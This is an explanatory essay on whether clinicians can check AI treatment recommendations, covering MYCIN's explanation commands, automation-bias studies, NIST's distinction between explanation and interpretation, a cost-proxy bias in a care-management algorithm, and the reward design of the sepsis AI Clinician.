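# Interpretable outputs in clinical AI: can clinicians check treatment recommendations against their purpose?

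## Treatment recommendations from AI and the clinicians who judge them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor, nurse or pharmacist information or advice about a particular patient. An old and simple example is an alert that the patient is allergic to a drug being ordered. With artificial intelligence, the software can also recommend treatment, such as which antibiotic to start, how much fluid to give over the next four hours, or which chemotherapy to use. The software usually does not carry out the recommendation. A clinician accepts, changes or rejects it, and is responsible for what happens to the patient.

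### What the software produces, and how

The outputs differ in how much of the decision they leave open. A risk score estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, and the clinician decides what to do about it. A diagnosis names a disease or assigns a finding to a category. A ranked list of treatments orders several options by expected benefit, so the clinician can at least see what came second. The narrowest output is a single drug or dose, shown without alternatives.

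Most research has gone into scores and diagnoses. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observe that nearly all AI work on sepsis aims to detect it early, and that early-warning systems in hospitals have tended not to change treatment or outcomes. They suspect that a warning has little effect unless it tells the doctor something both new and usable. Treatment recommendations are attractive in large part because they are designed to be usable.

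Four kinds of system produce these outputs. In a rule-based system, or expert system, people write medical knowledge as if–then rules, and a program applies them to the patient's data. A statistical model estimates a number, usually a probability, from patterns in the records of past patients. These models range from simple scores that a doctor can add up on paper to neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. A reinforcement learning system works out which action to take in each situation to earn the highest total numerical reward over a whole sequence of actions. A language model generates text after training on very large amounts of writing, and can produce a diagnosis, a care plan and reasons for both in the same fluent prose.

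Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to build the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. They divided the records of past patients into four-hour steps, and an algorithm grouped the patients' vital signs and laboratory values into 750 typical states. For each state, the program estimated which of 25 actions would most reduce deaths. Each action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The result is a treatment policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every patient state, and its advice to a doctor at any moment amounts to one cell in a five-by-five grid.

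### Why a treatment is harder to judge than a diagnosis

Researchers can often check a diagnosis against a more definitive test. *The Problem of Evaluation*, written by the developers of the 1970s antibiotic adviser MYCIN, gives the example of a new blood test for liver disease. Researchers can compare its results with biopsies from the same patients, but they have no comparable test for which drug to give.

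A patient's outcome does not show whether the recommended treatment was the best choice, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different one. Clinical trials compare groups of patients, so they measure average effects. In sepsis, according to Sivaraman and colleagues, decisions about fluids and vasopressors clearly matter on average, but their effect on an individual's outcome is largely unknowable. Doctors also change treatment as they see how the patient responds, which makes it hard to credit or blame any one decision for the outcome. Luck plays a part too, so a death does not show that the advice was bad. The MYCIN team noted that some patients die of an overwhelming infection despite the best available care, and that some recover on the wrong antibiotic.

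That leaves the opinion of experts, and experts differ. Yu, Fagan and colleagues measured how much in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: one from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, one each from a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions graded all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, the individual faculty members' between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student's 30%. In one case MYCIN proposed penicillin alone, as had four of the graders. The other four wanted a second drug with it and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

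The MYCIN team describe a later analysis of the same grades in *The Problem of Evaluation*. It found that any two of the specialists could be expected to disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. The panel had no two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. In 22 instances, a specialist gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient, perhaps because the doses differed, although the graders had been told to ignore doses. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones, so these figures probably overstate how often specialists disagree in general.

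The study had one objective test: whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the microbe that the laboratory eventually identified. MYCIN passed in all ten cases. So did the doctors who had treated the patients, but largely because they prescribed broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. This test can show that a treatment was adequate, but not whether it was a good choice given the side effects and the drawbacks of overprescribing.

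*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a paper on how to teach prescribing, points out that a diagnosis does not depend on the patient's preferences or on what is available, whereas the choice of treatment can depend on both and needs regular adjustment. Two people with the same disease and test results may therefore rightly receive different prescriptions. Clinicians have to judge a treatment recommendation on its merits for the particular patient, because there is usually no reference answer to check it against.

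### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

The developers of MYCIN, at Stanford, met this problem early and had a partial answer to it. Their program asked the doctor a series of questions and then recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. Its knowledge consisted of rules that the team had written with infectious-disease specialists. Each rule had a number for the strength of its inference. Under one rule, paraphrased from the program's English translation, if the organism is gram-negative (a matter of how it takes up a laboratory stain) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

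*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and the facts already established, such as the gram stain and the rod shape. It also prints the rule that needs the missing fact: given those findings, an infection from outside the hospital would point strongly to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut. A second WHY prints the reason for finding the category, which is to identify the organism. The command HOW works in the opposite direction, printing the rules that led to an established fact or, in the case of the gram stain, a reminder that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11. A doctor who distrusted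 that stain could see at once which conclusions depended on it.

MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe, who designed much of the system, had added a command that displayed the rule in use, in programming code, and the team realised that physicians would benefit from seeing the rule in English. Years later they surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own account, argues that physicians need to understand why advice is appropriate because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it, a reason that still applies.

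MYCIN could not always explain the reasons behind its treatment rules, though. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had entered that reason, so the program could only cite the rule. The omission is harmless if the doctor simply follows the rule, but a doctor considering an exception needs to know that the harm is discoloured teeth in order to weigh it against a dangerous infection.

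Most learned models offer less than this. MYCIN could print its steps because people had written them as readable statements, which the program used to reach its conclusions. Training produces no such statements. A dose recommended by the AI Clinician can be traced only to a table of estimated values, where the chosen action has a higher number than the other 24. A neural network produces its output through long chains of multiplication and addition, and the individual numbers do not correspond to clinical claims a doctor would recognise. Such systems are usually called black boxes, because users can see what goes in and what comes out but not how the system gets from one to the other. Complexity is one cause, and commercial secrecy is another, since even a simple formula is a black box to its users if the vendor does not disclose it. Language models readily write out reasons in plain English,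 but the text may not match the computation that produced the advice.

A black box can also perform badly for a long time before anyone notices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial risk score that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not tell the error rate from any single alert.

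### Automation bias

Even when clinicians are able to catch a mistake, having the AI's advice makes them less likely to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what it did not mention. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in medicine.

The best-known medical demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists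 gave the correct category. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience of the readers | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
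| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers got four in five mammograms wrong, and radiologists averaging more than 15 years of practice got more than half wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the category. In addition to the suggested category, the interface could show a heatmap of the system's results over the image.

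These percentages do not carry over to an ordinary screening clinic. As Sánchez notes, the AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so we can compare how the participants did with good and bad advice, but not how they would have done unaided. The experiment does show that experience reduces the effect without removing it.

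Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its test set had an unusually high share of errors. Human advice seems to cause a similar problem. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

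Mammography is, if anything, a favourable setting for catching mistakes, because the evidence is on the screen and a correct answer exists. Sánchez suggests that whether clinicians catch mistakes depends on how much effort checking takes, though nobody has yet tested this hypothesis directly. A reader can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but checking a conclusion written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. A trial of GPT-4, by now an old model, fits that account. On written diagnostic cases, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. Access gave the physicians almost no measurable benefit, possibly because they could not tell when to believe the model.

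Treatment recommendations are hard to check because there is no answer key, yet hospitals rely on clinicians to stop bad ones before they reach the patient. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes an account of the mechanism behind an output from an understanding of what the output means given the system's purpose and the user's goals. Either might help, and a system could display either beside a proposed drug or dose, along with much other information. What does it need to display for the clinician's review to be a real check?

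## What makes an output interpretable, and how that differs from explaining it

MYCIN could show its rule against giving tetracycline to young children but not the reason for it, so a doctor could learn how the program reached its advice without learning what the advice was for. Broniatowski gives these two kinds of knowledge separate names in his report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

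An explanation, in his usage, describes the mechanism that produced an output, such as the formula, the numbers in it and the order of the steps. It doesn't depend on who reads it or what they want to do. An interpretation relates the output to the purpose people designed the system for, and to the goals, values and preferences of the person using it. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

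Interpretability depends on the reader as well as the display, and Broniatowski wants designers to ask "interpretable for whom?" He also thinks an interpretable system should give no more detail than is needed for the decision.

He illustrates the difference with a framework from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers cope with complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Engineers can describe such a system at several levels, from the physical machine at the bottom to its purpose at the top. Asking "how?" moves down a level and asking "why?" moves up one. MYCIN's WHY command moved up a level or two but stopped well below the level of what the treatment would do for the patient.

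NIST soon took up the distinction. Its October 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risk defined explainability as whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability as whether its output helps them make a meaningful decision (NIST, 2021). The draft grouped both under how people perceive AI systems, apart from technical measures such as accuracy. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework published in 2023, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output "in the context of their designed functional purposes". Explainability concerns how the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework, but the changes that the White House requested in July 2025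 concern misinformation, diversity and climate change, and do not affect these definitions, according to the framework's online edition (NIST, 2023).

The framework's wording is looser than Broniatowski's in two places. First, its definition of interpretability mentions the designed purpose but not the user's goals and values, although the framework refers to the user a few lines later. This matters when designer and user want different things, as when a hospital installs a system to reduce antibiotic use but the doctor using it mainly wants the patient to get well. Second, NIST recommends improving interpretability by describing why a system made a recommendation, but "why" could mean either the mechanism or the meaning. If a doctor asks why the system advised against an antibiotic, "because the score was below the cut-off" describes the mechanism, and "because the drug would probably do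 more harm than good" gives the meaning.

### A sore throat, explained and interpreted

Broniatowski's medical example is an imaginary system that advises doctors whether to prescribe antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. Antibiotics work against bacteria and do nothing for the viruses that cause most of these illnesses. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest in statistics. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

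probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀))

The ten inputs (x₁ to x₁₀) are signs and symptoms: sore throat, pain when swallowing, fever, red and swollen tonsils with white patches or pus, tiny red spots on the roof of the mouth, swollen lymph nodes at the front of the neck, cough, runny nose, hoarseness and conjunctivitis. For this patient, the model estimates a 5–10% chance of a bacterial illness. The system recommends neither further testing nor antibiotics.

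An explanation of this advice lists the ten coefficients and the patient's ten values, and shows that they combine to give 5–10%. The doctor could repeat the arithmetic, find a total between −2.9 and −2.2, convert it to a percentage, and agree that the system had calculated correctly. She still would not know whether 5–10% is low enough to leave the patient untreated.

An interpretation begins with what matters to the people involved. Here, that means helping the patient recover, avoiding side effects, and avoiding unnecessary prescriptions, which encourage resistant bacteria that can harm other people. Based on these values, the system would report to the doctor that the likelihood of antibiotics helping is "virtually nil", that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that using them unnecessarily could harm others.

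Only the first of these statements depends on the patient's result. The other two are general facts about antibiotics that the model did not learn from its data, so somebody has to add them. Even the first goes beyond the model's output, which was an estimate of the chance of a bacterial infection. The chance that an antibiotic would help is lower, because many bacterial sore throats clear up without treatment. An interpretation therefore contains medical knowledge and value judgements from outside the model, and its quality depends on whoever supplied them.

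Broniatowski does not expect an expert to follow the advice automatically. The expert might give the drug because she knows that this patient is especially prone to bacterial infections, or as a precaution. She might also withhold it and arrange to see the patient again if the symptoms persist.

### Fuzzy-trace theory and how clinicians decide

The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that Valerie Reyna of Cornell University helped develop. According to the theory, people store information in two forms. The verbatim form keeps the exact words or numbers, and the gist keeps their bottom-line meaning. People form both in parallel, rather than deriving the gist from the verbatim form. When choosing between options, most adults rely on the simplest gist that distinguishes them. For quantities, the simplest gist is the difference between some and none. If that does not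 separate the options, people consider which has more or less, and then the exact figures.

*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) applies this to a well-known puzzle about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When experimenters describe the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies, most people prefer the gamble. All the options have the same average outcome. In terms of gist, saving some people is better than possibly saving none, while possibly losing nobody is better than certainly losing some.

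Prospect theory, the main rival to fuzzy-trace theory, attributes the reversal to how people perceive the sizes of gains, losses and probabilities. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* describes how researchers have tested the two theories against each other. If researchers leave out the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved, the contrast between some and none disappears, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the reversal will disappear too. Broniatowski thinks fuzzy-trace theory explains such experiments better than prospect theory does.

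The theory also predicts that people rely more on gist as they gain experience. Reyna reports that young children choose roughly according to the average outcome, and show the reversal in the disease puzzle only as they grow up. By the same reasoning, we would expect an experienced doctor to use a simple category of risk to decide, and a novice to work through the figures. Broniatowski concludes that a system's output must communicate the gist.

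The evidence that clinicians work this way is suggestive but thin. *Risk assessment and antibiotic prescribing decisions in children* is a vignette study in which British general practitioners read written cases of children with a cough, estimated the risk that each child would deteriorate, and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. Compared with a clinical prediction rule, they often underestimated the risk, yet 78% of their prescriptions were unnecessary even by their own estimates. Their risk estimates evidently did not settle whether they prescribed. This is consistent with doctors thinking "it could be bacterial, so treat", but also with other explanations, and the study was not designed to test fuzzy-trace theory. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, patients' expectations made physicians prescribe more without changing their estimates of the chance of bacterial infection.

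Interviews support the same conclusion. In *Understanding doctors' emergency department antibiotic prescribing decisions in children with respiratory symptoms*, junior and senior doctors in the UK described prescribing "just in case". Arar, Reyna and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Physician Decision Making in Inpatient Antibiotic Prescription*, did apply the theory directly, surveying hospital doctors about one hypothetical patient who might have a urinary tract infection. Of the 76 doctors they approached, 26 completed the survey. On a seven-point scale, these doctors agreed that antibiotics had benefits (5.54 on average) and risks (6.04), and they regarded the drugs as a necessary risk. Doctors would presumably agree that antibiotics have both benefits and risks whichever theory was right. Broniatowski's other evidence about physicians comes largely from emergency-department studies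 he co-wrote with Reyna and others, so independent support is scarce.

These studies concern how doctors think about antibiotics, and none of them involved a computer system that displayed a gist. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) tested the effect of showing users a gist, though with 205 online crowdworkers and a subject far from medicine. Participants used software that tracks how links spread on social media to judge whether a link belonged to a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone read a tutorial on how the software calculates its statistics, and a randomly chosen group also read a page titled "The Bottom Line" about what the statistics suggest. For example, it said that most links score 1 or lower on a measure of spread across platforms, and that a high score might indicate a campaign.

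The extra page helped people tell the links apart. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their ratings of a clearly coordinated link and an uncoordinated one grew from about one point to about two, a modest but statistically significant effect (p = 0.03). Participants who read the page did not rate the software as significantly more interpretable. Ratings of interpretability and explainability were closely correlated (0.74), so the two ideas may be less distinct to ordinary users than they are in theory. People who were better with numbers, or thought they were, found the output easier to make sense of.

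The group that did better had both the detailed tutorial and the gist, and received guidance that the other group lacked. The experiment therefore supports adding an account of what the numbers mean, but gives no reason to remove the numbers.

### Other meanings of the same words

Many computer scientists use "interpretable" for something closer to what NIST calls explainable. Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable when its builders have constrained its form to make it useful to someone, or to make it fit what is already known about the subject, for instance that a risk can only rise with the dose. She calls a black-box model explainable when someone has built a second model to account for it. Her case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions depends on this contrast. "Transparent model" is a less confusing name for a model simple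 enough for a person to follow from inputs to output, and "post hoc explanation" is a less confusing name for an account that a separate method computes afterwards.

In a much-cited 2017 paper, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or to present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition combines explaining and presenting, which Broniatowski separates. Under it, a list of coefficients and a statement about side effects could both qualify as interpretable if the reader understood them.

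Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers were using "interpretability" to mean several different things. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc interpretability, which concerns what other information users can get from it, for example through a written account, a picture or a similar case. Either kind may leave a doctor without a statement of what a recommendation would achieve for the patient.

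In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) treat interpretability as a quality of the explanation itself, meaning how well its audience can understand it. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation describes the underlying model. They complain that developers produce explanations that satisfy some technical definition but are of no use to the people who receive them. A doctor whose system warns of possible heart failure, they suggest, would want the relevant factors in order of importance, the patient's prognosis compared with that of other patients, and how the prognosis would change if some of those factors changed. The ranked factors describe the mechanism, and the comparison helps the doctor understand what the warning means, so a useful display may well combine the two.

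The practical effect of these definitions is clearest when each is applied to the sore-throat system showing only its coefficients and the patient's values.

| Who | What "interpretable" means | Is the sore-throat system interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, NIST | The user can tell what the output means, given the system's purpose | No, because nothing connects 5–10% to a reason for or against treatment |
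| Rudin | The model has a constrained form that is useful or fits existing knowledge | Probably, because it is a short formula |
| Lipton | Several things, including a transparent model and post hoc accounts of its output | Yes in the first sense, no in the second |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The system can explain or present something in terms a person understands | Only if the doctor understands coefficients |
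| Gilpin and colleagues | The audience can understand the explanation | Only if the doctor understands coefficients |

A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise this system as interpretable in Rudin's sense even if doctors did not understand what its advice meant. A neural network with a well-written statement of benefits and harms could meet NIST's criterion but not Rudin's.

### What an interpretation can hide

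"Virtually nil" understates a probability of 5–10%, which means that between one in twenty and one in ten patients with that result would have a bacterial infection. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* offers nearly the same phrase, "essentially none (nil)", as a possible gist of the risk of vaccination, where the chance of serious harm is far smaller. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, the rounding may determine the doctor's decision, because people choose largely on the difference between some and none. For the same 5–10% probability, a doctor who reads "virtually nil" will probably withhold the drug, while one who reads "a bacterial infection is possible" may prescribe it just in case, as the British emergency doctors did.

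The statement about harm to others also involves a value judgement. Reyna observes that clinicians think mainly about the individual patient and only secondarily about society, while public health officials think about averages across a population. A system that mentions antibiotic resistance gives weight to the public health view, and some doctors would dispute how much weight that view deserves when treating a patient.

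One argument for interpretations is that a bare recommendation rests on the same judgements without showing them. Somebody had to choose the probability below which the system advises against antibiotics, weighing missed infections against needless prescriptions. Putting that judgement into words at least lets the doctor disagree with it. The argument is convincing only if the 5–10% stays on the screen beside the words, because a doctor cannot question how a number was put into words if she has not seen it. It also matters whose values the words express. Broniatowski wants designers to elicit these values from users, since data alone rarely reveal them, and he leaves open how much of this work software could do without experts.

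An interpretation can also be clear but wrong. For example, a system could print the same three statements about a patient who has a bacterial infection and needs treatment. Explanations have a similar problem. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a companion NIST report that Broniatowski co-wrote, lists being meaningful to the audience and being accurate about the system's process as separate principles, because an explanation can be meaningful without being accurate. Readers are a weak safeguard against such errors. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people will accept an empty reason if it has the form of an explanation.

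Researchers can test an explanation by comparing it with what the model computed, but an interpretation makes claims about patients, so they have to compare it with what happens to patients. They could follow people whom the system placed at 5–10%, count how many had bacterial infections, and run a trial to find out whether antibiotics helped. A doctor treating one patient cannot do this, so she needs to know whether anyone else has. Phillips and colleagues add that a system should recognise cases outside the conditions it was designed for. A bird classifier shown a picture of an apple, for example, should report that it found no bird. Likewise, the sore-throat system should not give its "virtually nil" for a patient unlike those it was built for.

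The hardest objection to answer is that some checks require knowing how the system reached its recommendation. None of its ten inputs concerns the immune system. A doctor treating someone on immune-suppressing drugs needs to know that, and she could not learn it from the three statements about benefit and harm. Nor could she learn from them that the record contained "no fever" because nobody had taken the patient's temperature. In both cases she would find the problem in the list of inputs, which is part of the explanation. MYCIN's HOW command gave doctors the same kind of help.

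Other faults are harder to see from the output. Broniatowski discusses a pneumonia model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so intensively that they did well. Interpreting the output as "low risk" would have been easy to understand but dangerous to act on. He accepts that seeing the asthma rule could help a user decide whether to trust the model, but doubts that it would inform the treatment decision itself. He also concedes that the division between explanations for developers and interpretations for users is not absolute.

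This objection weakens the distinction but does not remove it. The doctor needs to know fairly little about the mechanism, and a system can show it in clinical language: which facts it used, what values it had for them, and which important facts it did not consider. She would gain little from seeing the coefficients. Developers and independent evaluators are better placed to find a fault like the asthma rule, since they have the time, the training and the records of thousands of patients. Broniatowski remarks that users will often assume that the developers implemented the algorithm correctly and trained it on representative data. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model suggests that a doctor can safely leave the mechanism to others only when somebody independent of the vendor has examined the system.

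## What a recommendation is for, and what the model was trained to achieve

Broniatowski ties the meaning of an output to the system's purpose, but "purpose" can mean three things. The intended purpose is the use the makers design and offer a system for, including who should use it, for which patients and to what clinical end. The training objective is the quantity the developers trained the model to predict or maximise. The patient's goals are what the individual patient wants from treatment, such as a longer life, less pain or a return home.

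A recommendation's purpose often differs from what the model was trained to achieve. Training requires a numerical target, which "good care" does not provide, so developers tend to choose something already in hospital records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes an early model that predicted intensive-care patients' fluid requirements for their second day with 77.8% accuracy. But records show how much fluid patients received, which may be more or less than they needed. Patients' goals are even harder to capture, because doctors usually learn them in conversation and may never write them down.

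### When cost stood in for need

The best-documented gap between a model's intended purpose and its training objective is in software that selects patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that American health systems use to fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The product's stated goal was to predict health needs, but its model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

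The American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because of unequal access to care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The researchers compared the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. At the score where the hospital automatically marked patients for enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

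The training objective was two steps away from the programme's purpose. Health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developers then measured needs by spending. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is attractive because it summarises a person's needs efficiently, is included in many data sets and requires no data cleaning.

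A doctor could not have found this fault by looking at the scores. The hospital asked primary care doctors to review patients who scored above the 55th percentile and gave them background information on each one, but any single score would have looked reasonable and, as a forecast of cost, probably was. The researchers found the problem because they knew what the model predicted and could compare its predictions with thousands of records. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new version, trained on a combination of cost and the number of chronic illnesses, reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

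### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

The AI Clinician recommends treatments, so its training objective can directly affect what a doctor gives the patient. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an Imperial College London announcement, Wighton described the system's purpose as helping to treat people with sepsis by finding the best treatment strategy for each patient. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) turned that purpose into a calculation in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

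1. They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and extracted 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and fluids already given. They used these to sort each four-hour period into one of the model's 750 patient states. From then on, the model treats everyone in the same state as the same patient.
2. They defined the 25 possible actions by dividing the doses of each drug into none and four ranges. The highest range starts at 530 ml over four hours for fluids and at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors.
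3. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and converted the counts into probabilities. They left out actions that doctors had taken fewer than five times in that state.
4. They gave the model a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. Nothing else earned or lost points.
5. An algorithm calculated the value of each action in each state, working from the rewards at the end of a patient's stay back to earlier decisions.
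6. For each state, the system recommends the action with the highest value, and gives the middle dose of the range as its advice.

The value in step 5 follows this equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. T is the probability of moving to that state, R is the reward on arriving there (zero unless the stay has ended), and the last term is the value of the best action available from there. Multiplying by 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. If we ignore that discount, the value is 200 times the patient's chance of survival, minus 100. A value of 80 corresponds to a 90% chance of survival, as long as the model's probabilities are right and later doses also follow its recommendations.

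The doctor sees none of this. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed the system's advice to intensive-care doctors. The advice itself was a dose of each drug in plain text, with no range or measure of confidence.

### What 90-day survival leaves out

The reward is +100 both for a patient who goes home well and for one who is alive on day 90 but permanently disabled. Pain, distress and kidney damage count only as far as they affect the chance of survival. The developers also tested the system on a second, much larger collection of records. It did not include survival at 90 days, so they used survival to hospital discharge instead. In the Boston records, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, which suggests that roughly two in five deaths within 90 days happened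 after discharge.

The developers removed patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, because the model would otherwise have learned from decisions that no longer aimed at survival. But their rule removed only patients who had received vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours of its end.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) describe a man whom this rule missed. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and used it to simulate what would happen to particular patients if its advice were followed, so that clinicians could compare the simulations with the medical notes. This man had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. The model recommended restricting fluids and vasopressors, and he survived in all five simulations, though neither treats cancer. In reality, 12 days after the recorded period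 ended, he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. Ji and colleagues point out that his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort while the model was still maximising survival.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had earlier objected that the objective ignored short-term goals, particularly correcting blood pressure, which is why doctors give fluids and vasopressors. In their own version of the system, they found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for much of a 15-hour stretch while the model recommended no treatment. They also criticised the four-hour steps. A patient's pressure can collapse and recover within one step because a doctor gave vasopressors. The summary of that step can then show a patient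 with normal pressure receiving vasopressors, and the model may learn to give the drug to people who do not need it. They also objected to how the developers estimated the policy's benefit, since by the same method giving no drugs at all usually scored better than the doctors' real treatment.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They said their critics had tested a very different model, built with one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, and had picked a single unusual case in which the doctors had also tolerated the low blood pressure. They agreed that their own model's four-hour steps were coarse. They defended rewarding the model for 90-day survival because trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and because treatments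 that improve short-term measurements sometimes make survival worse. They said they chose survival because "this is what matters to patients".

This is a good argument against rewarding the model for a normal blood pressure, which is only a means to an end, but it does not show that survival is the only goal, as the case of the man with lung cancer illustrates. The developers stressed that the system was a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

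Several of the developers later changed the objective. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated or giving the largest dose of vasopressor to someone whose pressure was already high. They then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. The new version recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. It made 18,929 hazardous decisions out of about 984,000, down from 20,079 for the original model. The doctors who had treated the patients made 21,489. Even the original model left low pressure untreated less often than the doctors did, which partly answers Jeter and colleagues.

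The size of the penalty is also a value judgement. On the original scale, where 200 points separate life from death, a 30-point penalty equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. The researchers chose it by trial and error, increasing the penalty until the advice changed, and did not offer it as a clinical estimate of how bad each hazard is. A doctor who receives a dose recommendation from the retrained system could not tell that this trade-off had helped to produce it.

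### A dose that six patients had received

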